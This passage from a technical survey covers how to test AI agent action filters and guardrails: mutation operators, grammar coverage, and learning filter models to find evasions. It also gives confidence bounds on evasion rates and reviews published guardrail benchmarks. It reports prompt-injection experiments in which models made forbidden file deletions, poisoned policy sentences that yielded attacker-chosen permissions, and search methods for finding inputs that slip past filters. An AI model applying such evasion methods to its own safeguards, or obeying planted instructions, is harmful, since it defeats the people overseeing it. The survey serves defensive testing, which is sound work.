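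They wrote eight mutation operators and applied them to graphs from four sets of policy documents. In the first run, the verifier missed all 60 unjustified permissions that they added to two of the graphs. The verifier derived its tests from the policy's sentences, and no sentence corresponded to the added permissions, so no test examined them. Someone checking only the permissions that the policy mentions would miss them too.

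The researchers then required every permission and prohibition in the graph to record the sentence it came from. With this check, the verifier detected all of the added permissions instead of none, and its overall result rose from 855 of 918 mutants to 915, or 99.7%. In the remaining three, the planted fault was in a part of the graph that the verifier had already flagged for an existing error, so the verifier's measurements didn't change.

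The improvement depends on how the researchers planted the fault. Their added permissions had no source sentence, whereas a real translation mistake usually has one, because the system misread something in the policy. The new check detects a missing label, so a wrong permission with a label can still pass. Habib and colleagues demonstrated this by inserting 24 malicious sentences into a policy document. The system produced the permission the attacker wanted for 16 of them. In total, 19 sentences led to well-formed entries, which the verifier accepts because it treats the source document as trusted.

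Habib and colleagues also acknowledged that they had designed the eight operators to match the verifier's own checks. They called success on such faults "necessary but not sufficient" and based four further operators on errors their system had made. The verifier detected between 96.7% and 99.2% of the faults from each of three of these operators, but only 11 of 120 (9.2%) from the fourth. That operator replaces the object of a permission with the larger category that contains it. For example, permission to use a patient's identification number becomes permission to use the whole patient record, including the password. The resulting permission is well formed, has a genuine source sentence and contradicts nothing.

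Across all 12 operators, the verifier caught 1,220 of 1,338 faults, or 91%, but the detection rate differed greatly between harmless and dangerous faults. It caught 99.3% of the faults that only denied legitimate access. It also caught all 438 structural faults that the researchers classed as failing open, such as added permissions. But it caught only 69 of the 183 faults, or 37.7%, that widened access in a plausible way. In an action filter, faults of this last kind would let harmful calls through.

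In a pilot, the researchers tried another check that flags a permission if its source sentence names something more specific than the permission covers. It found 114 of the 120 faults from the fourth operator and also flagged 2.3% to 5.3% of the correct permissions for an expert to review.

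## How much of the space of possible actions has a test covered?

Mutation testing needs a list of planted faults, and the result depends heavily on who wrote the list. *Coverage* is a simpler measure that needs no planted faults. The tester defines a set of elements, such as the rules of a grammar or of a filter, and reports the share that the test suite exercises. Tests can't find faults in elements they never exercise, so low coverage is a bad sign. High coverage is harder to interpret, because it depends on which elements the tester chose to count.

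Take the warehouse filter with one rule for each name of Depot 7, and suppose that the agent can ship goods by tool call, by typing a command or through the staff website. The tester could count several things:

| What the tester counts | Fewest tests for 100% | What can remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives in the grammar | 4 | most pairs of item and name |
| Items and names in each argument order | 8 | some pairs of item and name |
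| Pairs of item and name | 12 | each pair in the other argument order |
| Filter rules triggered | 3 | any name without a rule |
| Forbidden effects attempted | 1 | every other way of writing the call |
| Routes to the effect | 3 | any route that nobody listed |

### Grammar rules and their combinations

The warehouse grammar has nine alternatives: two argument orders, four items and three names. Each call uses one of each kind, so four calls are enough to use all nine. A suite of four calls that does so will expose a filter that has no rule for "HD7", because at least one of the calls uses that name.

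A test of four calls may miss a narrower fault. Suppose the rule for "HD7" lists the forbidden items one by one but omits tiles, because it was written before the warehouse stocked them. The filter now allows tiles to go to "HD7" and blocks every other forbidden call. The test reveals this only if one of its calls happens to pair tiles with "HD7". Pairing every item with every name takes at least 12 calls.

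*Systematically Covering Input Structure* (Havrikov and Zeller, 2019) proposed a general way to count combinations of grammar symbols. It treats a grammar as a graph in which each symbol points to the symbols that can appear directly beneath it. A *k-path* is a chain of k symbols in this graph, and *k-path coverage* is the share of all such chains that occur in the test inputs. With k = 1, full coverage requires every symbol. With k = 2, it requires every symbol under each of its parents, as *From Input Coverage to Code Coverage* (Havrikov, Kampmann and Zeller, 2023) explains.

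The number of chains grows quickly with their length. In Havrikov and Zeller's grammar for arithmetic, the formula x+42 covers 13 of 40 symbols (33%), 13 of 126 chains of two (10%) and 12 of 526 chains of three (2%). There are 10,247 chains of five. Their generator picks an uncovered chain, reaches it by the shortest path through the grammar, and marks as covered any other chains the new input contains. For Markdown, a language for formatting text, it needed an average of 653 files to cover every symbol and 11,409 to cover every chain of five.

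Because the chains run from parent to child, k-path coverage doesn't always combine side-by-side choices. In the warehouse grammar, the item and the name are both directly beneath the call. With k = 2, each item and each name must appear in each argument order, which takes eight calls. A higher k requires nothing more, so a suite with full k-path coverage can still miss tiles going to "HD7". If the grammar's author had given each item its own rule, with the name beneath it, k = 2 would have required every pair. The same suite can therefore fully cover one grammar but not the other, even though both generate the same 24 calls.

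All these metrics also measure coverage only of what the grammar contains. Suppose Depot 7 has a fourth name in the database, "Quay Store", which the grammar lacks. A test with all 24 calls has 100% coverage by every grammar metric but never tries that name. If the tester adds it to the grammar, coverage of the alternatives falls from 9/9 to 9/10, although the tests haven't changed.

Drawing the names from the database would have avoided this gap. Programs can also infer a grammar from sample inputs or code, but the result needs checking. *How Good are Input Grammar Miners* found that earlier evaluations of these programs were strongly biased towards short, possibly unrealistic inputs, and used k-path coverage to measure how many combinations the inferred grammars contain.

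Some conditions don't appear in a grammar. Vikram and Padhye (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, give an example from a compiler for a small version of Python. In one run, 822 inputs reached the code that checks the types of two added values, but only 24 added lists with different element types, the case that led to the most further code. A grammar metric would count addition as covered with or without those 24 inputs. In the warehouse, a condition missing from the grammar might be whether an inspector has condemned the floor.

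Invalid tests can also inflate coverage. *FirmReBugger* (2026), which concerns fuzzers for the software built into devices, describes a run in which more than 35% of the apparent coverage came from exploiting a bug that let the fuzzer jump to code it could not otherwise have reached. For an action filter, the nearest equivalent is a broken call that happens to use a rare grammar rule. The tester can avoid this by counting only calls that the oracle has confirmed as harmful.

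### Filter rules, effects and routes

A tester with access to the filter can record which of its rules the tests trigger. This can reveal a misspelled rule that never matches anything and might otherwise go unnoticed. But an evasion is a call that no rule stopped, so rule coverage, the share of rules triggered, reflects only the calls the filter catches. The warehouse's original filter has only one rule, so a single blocked call brings its coverage to 100%.

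Tests can also trigger a rule without being able to detect its removal. Suppose the filter again has the extra rule against sending paint to "Depot 7", and every call in the suite ships paint. A call with that name triggers both this rule and the general one, so both count as covered. If someone deletes the general rule, the paint rule still blocks the call, so the suite doesn't detect the deletion. The mutation score would reveal this weakness.

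Counting forbidden effects doesn't require access to the filter, and it can include effects that no rule covers. The warehouse has only one forbidden effect, the arrival of goods at Depot 7, but larger systems have hundreds. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, measured something close to this in the ten multi-agent systems that they later used for mutation testing. They count four kinds of element: agents reached, permitted tools used, prohibitions exercised and handovers made. A prohibition counts as exercised only if the test produces a visible event, such as a refusal or a blocked call. Otherwise, an agent that did nothing would cover every prohibition.

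For each element, a language model had up to five tries at writing a request that would exercise it. After each try, the model received a record of what the agents had done. The requests exercised 45 of 65 permitted uses of tools (69%) and 31 of 41 handovers (76%). A prohibition counted as exercised only if an agent attempted the forbidden call, which happened for 23 of 248 prohibitions (9%).

Kahani and Bagherzadeh describe these 23 attempts as violations, which is reasonable if they are testing the agent. But the surrounding software refused each call, so none was an evasion. Someone testing that software would conclude that 225 prohibitions remained untested, because the targeted forbidden call never reached it.

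The count of 23 may also be slightly low. In the customer-service system, none of the four targeted attempts succeeded, but a request aimed at one prohibition led a different agent to attempt another of the four forbidden calls. The paper's formal definition counts an element as covered if any test exercises it, so that system's coverage would be one in four.

Some elements may be impossible to cover. In an investment system, 11 of the 24 permitted tool uses remained uncovered, and many of these were really handovers that the test software couldn't call as tools. Testers should leave such elements out of the denominator, as with equivalent mutants, but they have to identify them first.

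An agent may also have several routes to the same effect. Kahani and Bagherzadeh treat each tool as a single point and ignore how it works, so their metrics don't distinguish routes inside a tool. A tester could instead count combinations of effect and route. For the warehouse, shipping to Depot 7 by tool call, by command and through the website would count as three combinations. As with names, a route missing from the tester's list doesn't lower the score.

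Grammars can help here too, because they can describe more than text. Havrikov and Zeller write one for the steps a customer takes through a shopping website, and another for the valid combinations of operating system, database and web server. Of the five valid combinations in their example, three cover every component and four cover every pair. Covering a conversation with another system is harder, because the tester doesn't control the replies. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) applies k-path coverage to these exchanges. Its generator plans a series of messages towards an uncovered path and abandons the run if the other system's replies lead elsewhere. Testing a filter through a live agent is hard for much the same reason.

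Even a suite that covers every call by every route can miss harm that takes several calls. *FuzzySQL* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a crash in MySQL that required statements from four separate test cases. Each statement was reasonable alone, and the crash occurred only because the database retained the effects of the earlier ones. A suite could contain all of these statements and never run them in a harmful order on the same database.

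### Comparing a model of the filter with a grammar

The metrics above describe which tests someone ran. *Back in Black* (Argyros, Stais et al., 2016) introduced a more ambitious method, Grammar Oriented Filter Auditing, which aims either to find an attack in a given grammar that passes the filter or to establish that there is none.

It applies to filters made of regular expressions, which are text patterns in a standard notation. Such a filter is equivalent to a *finite-state machine*, which reads text one character at a time and stores only its current state, one of a fixed number. A machine that searches for "Depot 7" needs eight states, one for each number of characters matched so far, from zero to seven.

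If the tester has both the filter and the grammar, an algorithm can determine whether the grammar generates any strings that the filter doesn't match, and exactly which ones. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because neither the filter nor the grammar is an arbitrary program.

If the filter is hidden, the tester has to learn a model of it. In their presentation of *Back In Black*, Argyros and colleagues describe a method that sends queries to the filter, builds a model from the verdicts, and compares the model with the grammar. If the model predicts that an attack will pass, the method tries that attack on the real filter. The search succeeds if the filter allows the attack. Otherwise, the method uses the verdict to correct the model. The search ends without an attack when the model predicts that the filter will block everything in the grammar.

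The mathematical guarantee comes from earlier work on learning such machines. It assumes an oracle that can confirm a correct model or supply a string on which the model is wrong. With that help, a standard algorithm recovers the filter exactly, using at most

n²(a + 1) + n log m

queries, where n is the number of states, a is the number of characters in the alphabet, and m is the length of the longest string the oracle supplies. For a filter with 7 states and an alphabet of 92 characters, the first term is 4,557. The smallest filter that Argyros and colleagues tested had this size, and the standard algorithm needed 4,389 queries.

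Most of these queries are redundant because nearly all characters have the same effect in any one state. Argyros and colleagues' algorithm groups such characters and splits a group only when a counterexample requires it. They tested it on 15 filters, with 7 to 179 states each, from the firewalls ModSecurity and PHPIDS. The algorithm reduced the number of queries about 15-fold on average, with a range of 2.5-fold to 35-fold.

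In that comparison, the researchers had the filters and could check each model perfectly. A tester without the filter can only compare the model with the grammar. To find out how much this matters, the researchers needed a grammar in which no attack passes, so they used each filter as its own grammar, which meant that the filter blocked every string in it. The method recovered 90% of the filter's states on average.

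The method recovered between 81% and 100% of the states for 14 of the filters in this average, but only 9% (16 of 179) for the largest. Someone without access to the filters would have seen the same result for every filter, that no attack was found, and couldn't have calculated what share of the states the model contained.

So finding an attack that passes is much stronger evidence than finding none. If an attack passes, the real filter has allowed the string, and the tester only has to confirm that it does harm. An empty search shows only that the tester's model of the filter would block everything in the grammar. For example, a model of the warehouse filter might wrongly predict that the filter blocks any call containing "Depot" or "HD7". The model would then predict that all 24 calls fail, and the search would end without trying "Harbour Depot".

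The method gave the right answer in an experiment where the researchers could compute that answer independently. They combined two PHPIDS rules and repeatedly removed successful attacks from a small grammar. The method found a passing attack in each of the first three grammars and none in the fourth, which contained none. Each search took fewer than 1,900 queries. They also tested five firewalls with a grammar of general SQL and found a valid statement that passed each one, but these statements weren't necessarily attacks.

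Argyros and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the grammar. A grammar that is too broad will include some string that passes trivially, and one that is too narrow will give a poor model. The method isn't designed to discover new kinds of attack. They also point out that any analysis based only on verdicts is incomplete. A filter might block everything except one secret string of 20 characters. With an alphabet of 92 characters, there are about 2 × 10³⁹ such strings, and a tester who can only send queries has no efficient way to find the right one.

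There is no equivalent guarantee for classifiers built on language models. The existing guarantee is useful only when a filter has few states. By the formula above, a filter with a million states could need about 10¹⁴ queries, and a language model can distinguish far more than a million situations. The learning algorithm also assumes that a string always receives the same verdict, but a language model's verdict may vary between runs and depend on the rest of the conversation. Argyros and colleagues suggest that other types of filter may need "totally different models".

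A tester could still use the method to look for evasions of such a classifier, because the tester can check each one against the real filter. Argyros and colleagues found evasions of live installations of ModSecurity and PHPIDS, even though both included components that a finite-state machine can't represent. But if the search found nothing, the grammar could still contain an evasion.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

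Most of the evidence concerns *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that the tests run. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. They found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the number of bugs it found, but the fuzzer with the highest coverage didn't reliably find the most bugs. A strong overall correlation still allows fuzzers with similar results to rank differently on the two measures. Böhme and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether both measures rank fuzzers in the same order. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since bugs are much rarer than newly covered code.

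Havrikov and Zeller's results are also mixed. They compared their generator with Grammarinator, an established grammar-based tool, using the same number of files from each. With k = 3, their files covered more code in 23 of 24 programs. With k = 5, and excluding four errors that the researchers thought were probably not real faults, their generator found six errors that Grammarinator missed, and Grammarinator found one that theirs missed. In Txtmark, a Markdown converter, their files covered slightly more code (65% of branches against 64%) but triggered one of the errors in only 6% of runs, compared with 98% for Grammarinator.

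A larger test suite tends to have higher coverage and more chances to detect a fault. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tried to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of size. According to the conclusions quoted by the website Never Work in Theory (2021), the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was moderate to high when they ignored suite size, but typically dropped to low to moderate when they controlled for it.

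The warehouse filter that allows tiles to go to "HD7" shows how this can happen. Two of the 24 forbidden calls reveal the fault, one in each argument order. The chance that a suite of different calls includes at least one of them is:

| Suite | Chance of revealing the fault |
|---|---|
| 4 calls chosen at random | 31% |
| 4 calls that use every alternative | 33% |
| 12 calls chosen at random | 76% |
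| 12 calls that pair every item with every name | 100% |

Tripling the size of the random suite helps a lot here, but covering every alternative barely helps. Covering every pair also helps, because this fault affects a pair. Coverage seems most useful when the elements it counts resemble the faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes asked whether coverage predicts effectiveness once suite size is held fixed. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) instead compared kinds of coverage across many projects, because a developer usually has only one suite to judge. It found that statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run, was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite detects. This result is more favourable to coverage, but the two are compatible because the best of several predictors can still be a modest one.

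Fuzzers often find bugs without increasing coverage. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), a study of a million fuzzing sessions, reports that coverage rose in about 52% of the sessions that found bugs and 21% of those that found none. Full coverage also doesn't guarantee that a fuzzer will find bugs. In one case in *Fuzzwise* (2025), a fuzzer covered all of a Java program's code within five minutes but didn't produce inputs that were effective at triggering errors.

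Many fuzzers also use coverage to choose their next input, keeping inputs that reach new code. Vikram and Padhye found that this significantly increased the code reached by generators that people had written. For generators that an AI agent had written after studying the program, the increase was typically less than 3% and not statistically significant. These results are for code reached, not bugs found. They suggest that a tester who already has a good generator may still want to measure coverage but gain little from using it to choose inputs.

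Code coverage probably predicts evasions less well than it predicts crashes. Crashes occur in code that exists, but many evasions occur because nobody wrote the necessary rule, so there is no code to cover. Grammar coverage can include names that the filter lacks, but only if the grammar's author knew them.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh say their mutation experiments on agent workflows confirm that high coverage does not imply a high mutation score for ordinary suites, which appears to disagree with Böhme and colleagues. The claim is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it, because none of the ordinary suites had high coverage. The two that imitated everyday testing targeted none of the 248 prohibitions, so they targeted at most 155 of the 403 elements (38%). The random suite targeted a tenth. The suites with the lowest and highest coverage also had the lowest and highest mutation scores,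 as the fuzzing studies would predict, though suite size may explain part of this.

The more useful disagreement is about which elements to cover. Fuzzing studies usually combine all of a program's code into one percentage, but in Kahani and Bagherzadeh's results, the kind of element a suite covers matters greatly. By the structural criterion, the developer's quick tests, which targeted no prohibitions, detected 93% of the faults in tools but only 58% of the faults in restrictions. A single coverage figure for an agent could therefore be high because the tests used every permitted tool, even if they never attempted most of the forbidden effects. Anyone testing an action filter should report coverage of permitted tools and forbidden effects separately.

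## What can be inferred when a test finds no evasion?

If a filter blocks all 300 forbidden calls that a tester sends, its measured evasion rate is zero, but a filter that misses one call in 500 would pass the same test more than half the time. A test that finds no evasion can only put an upper bound on how often the filter fails, and that bound depends on how the tester chose the calls.

Let p be the probability that the filter allows a randomly generated forbidden call. If the calls are independent, the chance that none of n gets through is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

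p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If n independent tests find no evasion, the upper bound at 95% confidence on p, the probability that a test evades the filter, is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is approximately 3/n.

| Clean tests (n) | Upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
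| 900 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Thirty clean tests, the size of one probe in Yang's *AgentTrust*, would be compatible with a filter that misses almost one call in ten.

A tester who always calculates bounds this way will set one too low at most 5% of the time, but the 95% is not the probability that the bound is correct for a particular filter. The bound applies only to calls from the generator used in the test. If the generator always writes "Depot 7", the bound for the original warehouse filter falls towards zero as the test continues, although the filter still allows the other two names.

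### When some calls get through

If the test finds k evasions, the same reasoning gives an exact binomial interval for the evasion rate. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer evasions would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. For example, three evasions in 300 calls give a measured rate of 1% and an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%.

When a test finds no evasions, the lower limit on the evasion rate is zero, so the bound above puts the full 5% error probability on the upper limit. Software that always reports two-sided intervals puts only 2.5% there, so for 300 tests with no evasions it gives an upper limit of 1.2% instead of 1.0%. Both are correct, but a report should state which it uses.

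These intervals are wide for small tests. Anthropic's two-pass classifier missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, which must mean nine of them, and the interval is about 8% to 30%. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts, and the interval is about 4% to 7%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two rates, if the cases in each set were independent.

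### A thousand variants of one call

Generated tests are rarely independent. Suppose the warehouse now stocks 50 items, and a tester has collected 20 of the many names that people use for Depot 7. The tester sends every item to every name, 1,000 calls in all, and the filter blocks them all. Treating each call as a separate observation gives a bound of 0.3%. But if the filter checks only the name, all 50 calls with the same name get the same verdict, so the tester has made only 20 observations and the bound is 14%.

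The same problem arises when the filter fails. If it allows all 50 calls that use one of the 20 names, the measured evasion rate is 5% whether calls or names are counted. The interval is 3.7% to 6.5% for 50 of 1,000 calls, and 0.1% to 25% for one of 20 names. The wider interval is the right one for predicting how the filter will handle names outside the sample.

Calls from one template often behave similarly without being identical. A standard approximation for the number of independent tests is

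n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of calls per template. The *intraclass correlation* ρ is 1 if calls from the same template always get the same verdict and 0 if the template makes no difference. For 1,000 clean calls from 20 templates:

| Correlation within a template (ρ) | Independent tests, roughly | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
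| 1 | 20 | 14% |

A tester can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because every verdict is the same. Resampling the results doesn't help, since every resample also contains only zeros. Past tests offer little guidance. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, measured how often language models delete files when a planted instruction tells them to, using 50 prompts with ten repetitions each. The correlation between repetitions of a prompt ranged from about 0 for some models to 0.97 for another. A tester with no better information should probably assume that ρ is 1 and use the number of templates as the sample size.

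In another of Leong's experiments, 37 models received conversations in which a notice had replaced the planted instruction. In two of the four scenarios, none of the 10,245 responses contained the forbidden call. If the responses were independent, the upper bound on the rate of forbidden calls would be 0.03%, but they came from only 74 combinations of model and scenario, so Leong reports 4.0% and adds that even the combinations aren't independent. Even that bound may be too low. Each of these two scenarios had only one fixed text in this condition, so for estimating the rate in another scenario, rather than for a 38th model, there are only two observations, which give a bound of 78%. In both of the remaining scenarios, some models made the call even without the planted instruction.

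Even templates can overstate the variety of a test if they all exercise the same part of the filter. Leong also built a prototype gate that checks where a deletion would take effect. It blocked all 83 attempts to delete files outside the permitted area, which would give a bound of 3.5% if the attempts had been independent, but they came from a small set of texts and three models. The attempts were of three kinds, and an older version of the gate's check would have allowed all 34 attempts of one kind. If the test had contained only the other 49, the older check would apparently have passed with a bound of 5.9%.

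Testers should therefore group results by cause as well as by template. Evasions that a single repair would stop can be grouped together. If the warehouse filter misses two names because both entered the database after the blocklist was last updated, the test has found one fault. For blocked calls, the tester can record which rule or check stopped each one. The tester might then report that the filter blocked 1,000 calls from 20 templates, all with one rule. If the tester sampled the templates at random, the bound should use 20 as the sample size. Causes are seldom sampled at random, so it is better to report their number without a bound.

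Knowing why the filter blocked every test case can also justify more confidence than the statistics alone. For example, if a single rule blocked them all by comparing database record numbers instead of names, it will also block listed names that were never in the test.

### Repeated attempts

Someone trying to get past a filter can often try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

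1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 63%.

A clean test is weak evidence that a filter will withstand a persistent attacker. If the true evasion rate equals the 95% upper confidence bound from n clean tests, another n attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the definition of the bound. To show with 95% confidence that k attempts have at most a 5% chance of any success, a tester needs about 58 × k clean tests (58 is the ratio of the logarithms of 0.05 and 0.95). For 100 attempts, that is about 5,800 independent tests, or 5,800 different templates if variants of the same template don't count as independent.

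An attacker's attempts often aren't independent. A filter made of fixed rules gives the same verdict every time it receives the same call in the same state. Suppose such a filter always allows the same 1% of forbidden calls and blocks the rest. An attacker who picks one forbidden call at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, whereas one who picks 100 different forbidden calls at random has about a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from the verdicts may do better still.

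A filter built on a language model might instead allow every forbidden call 1% of the time. Its evasion rate is also 1%, but if the same call is sent 100 times, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. A test that sends each call once can't distinguish the two filters, so testers should repeat at least some calls.

A few repetitions may miss an evasion that rarely succeeds. Leong ran 250 pairs of model and prompt three times each, and 224 pairs gave the same result every time. This agreement suggests nearly deterministic behavior but doesn't rule out rare successes. Leong points out that if each trial had an independent 1% chance of success, all three repetitions would still agree 97% of the time.

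The system can also change between attempts. Under matched conditions, one hosted model made the forbidden call in 1 of 126 trials on one of the provider's server configurations and in 16 of 74 on another. An upper bound calculated from the first set would have been far too low for the second.

### Testing as species discovery

The bounds so far use only the number of tests and the number of evasions. A tester can usually observe more, such as which rules each call triggered and how the tool responded. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses this kind of information by treating software testing as a survey of species. An ecologist who has caught many insect species only once can expect the forest to contain others not yet caught. In software testing, each input corresponds to an insect and the behaviour it triggers to a species.

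If f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour is roughly

f₁ / n.

This is the Good–Turing estimator. Of the n tests, f₁ showed a behaviour that no other test showed, so each of them would have shown something new if it had come last. The next test is in the same position as a last one, so f₁/n estimates the probability that it will show something new.

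Böhme illustrates this with a week-long run of AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on an image-processing library. AFL counts the different paths that inputs take through a program. After 12 hours, it had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred only once, and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

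An undiscovered crash would be a new behaviour, so the species estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. If the inputs are independent, 3/n gives a tighter limit, which after 12 hours is about 5 in 100 million, roughly 150 times lower. The species estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue. Suppose a filter has blocked 1,000 calls, and 40 of them each triggered a combination of rules that no other call did. About 4% of further calls would then trigger a new combination, which is a good reason to keep testing even though no call has got through.

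Böhme also estimates what share of the reachable behaviours a test has found, based on how many were seen once and how many twice. After 12 hours, the estimate for AFL was 78%, which implied about 6,400 paths in total. By the end of the week, the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too low and the actual share closer to 91%.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests applying the method to mutation testing, treating each mutant as a species, to estimate how many mutants a longer test could detect. This could help when nobody knows how many of the undetected mutants are equivalent. Like grammar coverage, all these estimates leave out inputs the fuzzer can't generate, as Böhme acknowledges.

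### Corrections for adaptive and dependent tests

The Good–Turing estimator assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. The fuzzer AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new paths and generates later inputs from them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias*. The probability of finding a particular error increases as the fuzzer learns, so an estimate from earlier tests can be too low. The same applies to a search that learns from a filter's verdicts. Its first 1,000 blocked calls may be a poor guide to the next 1,000, because the search will use what it has learned to choose calls more likely to evade the filter.

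*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes two kinds of correction, proposed in earlier work, for estimates of the chance of a new discovery that are too low. One discards older data each time the fuzzer adds an input to its collection, and counts only the behaviours seen exactly once since then. The other keeps a separate count for each input in the collection, estimates the chance of a discovery from each, and averages the estimates, weighted by how likely the fuzzer is to choose each input next. According to Lee and Böhme, the second performed best in the 2021 experiments, and the first sometimes still gave estimates that were too low.

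Lee and Böhme correct an error in the opposite direction. A single input can reach many new pieces of code at once, and the original estimator counts each piece separately. In their invented example, the 100th test enters an unexplored part of a program and raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reach at least one such piece. Three tests do, so the estimate is 0.03.

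On eight real programs with non-adaptive fuzzing, the median error of their estimator was a fifth of the original estimator's. The error fell by 98% for one program but only 5% for another. Combining the new count with the 2021 correction for adaptive fuzzing reduced the error by up to a factor of ten. In filter testing, overestimates mostly waste time, but underestimates could lead a tester to stop early and trust a weak filter. The adaptive case is therefore more worrying, and Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues still describe adaptive bias as an obstacle to estimating how much of a program a modern fuzzer could ever reach.

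### One run is one observation

A randomized search can find an evasion in one run and miss it in the next. If a search finds an evasion in 30% of its runs, the chance that it finds nothing is 70% in one run, 17% in five runs and about 0.002% in 30 runs.

Fuzzing researchers have often neglected repeated runs and statistical tests. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees et al., 2018) found that 17 of 32 fuzzing papers didn't state their number of runs. It recommended comparing a new fuzzer with a reasonable baseline over many runs and testing the difference statistically. Its own experiments used 30 runs. A paper that reports an average over several runs should also account for how much they vary. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that none of the evaluations it listed had used 30 runs, and that only one had reported a standard measure of the size of the difference. *SoK* (Schloegel et al.,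 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and tried to reproduce the results of eight. It also recommended relevant baselines, programs with known bugs and enough runs for a statistical test.

These papers mostly concern claims that one fuzzer beats another, where a weak baseline makes the new fuzzer look good. A weak search likewise makes a filter look good when a test finds no evasion. In Appelt and colleagues' experiments, two existing tools found no attack that passed ModSecurity, although many other attacks did.

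Testers can check whether a fuzzer finds bugs by running it on programs with known bugs, and they can check an evasion search the same way by running it on mutants of the filter. If the search can't find the gap left by a deleted rule, its failure to find a gap in the real filter is very weak evidence that none exists.

### A null result from 900 queries

Leong's paper, first published in August 2026 and substantially corrected in October, also reports an adaptive search against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. None of the search's 900 queries produced the forbidden tool call. Putting n = 900 into the formula would give a success rate below 0.33%, but Leong doesn't draw that conclusion.

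The formula requires 900 independent draws from a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive search chooses its queries based on earlier ones, so there is no fixed set to which the 0.33% could apply. An adaptive search that finds no evasion may well be stronger evidence than a static test of the same size that finds none, but no formula converts that evidence into a rate. If the whole search counts as one trial, then n = 1 and the bound is 95%.

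The experiment didn't test a filter either. The model itself decided whether to make the call, so the result shows only how readily this model proposes a forbidden action. A filter placed behind it could have any evasion rate.

A zero can also come from the test setup, and Leong found two such cases elsewhere in the study. In one experiment, all 500 trials of one model failed because the service rejected a setting, and the software recorded them as refusals. In another, an openly available model never carried out a planted deletion in 100 trials, but it never carried out an authorised deletion delivered in the same way either. When one more user message told it to proceed, it carried out the authorised deletion in 50 of 50 trials. The zero probably arose because the test ended the conversation too early, not because the model resisted the attack.

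Testers can detect false zeros of this kind by checking that a permitted call goes through under the same conditions. For Claude Sonnet 5 there is only indirect evidence. In a separate experiment where nothing forbade the deletion, it made the call in 71 of 150 trials, so it could make such calls, though in a different set-up. Leong's adaptive searches also succeeded against another model, but they used different language models to write their attempts, so they don't show that the search against Claude Sonnet 5 was capable.

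Repeating the whole search would give a usable bound on how often it finds an evasion. If 30 independent searches of 900 queries each found nothing, the tester could say with 95% confidence that at most 9.5% of such searches would succeed against the same model. This would take 27,000 queries, and the bound would apply only to that search method.

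## What do benchmarks of agent guardrails measure, and what do they report?

Most people who deploy a filter rely on published benchmarks instead of searching for evasions themselves. These benchmarks are fixed sets of cases, each with a right answer. Their scores may reflect how often agents finish their tasks, or how well a product recognises abusive text, and have little to do with evasion resistance.

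*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) plants faults in records of agents' tool calls and tests whether guardrails detect them. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four commercial products on text prompts. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents complete office tasks with and without guardrails. Sankar and colleagues (LeanGuard), Sigdel and Baral (a permission layer) and Yang (AgentTrust) each built and tested a filter.

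| Source | Unit judged | Size | Source of the right answers | Harmful calls rewritten to look different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | record of calls, up to the faulty one | about 90 for each of 12 faults, plus harmless ones | the planted fault | none |
| Li and colleagues | one text prompt | 1,018 | human reviewers at a vendor | no tool calls |
| Naik and colleagues | whole task | 580 | a language model, checked by two people | none |
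| Sankar and colleagues | whole task | five models on two existing benchmarks | formal rules and the benchmarks' own scoring | attacks target the agent |
| Sigdel and Baral | single call and whole task | 225 runs | the planted misuse | none |
| Yang | single call | 300 and 630 | Yang's written criteria | few in the first set, 15% or 19% of the second |

### Scores for whole tasks

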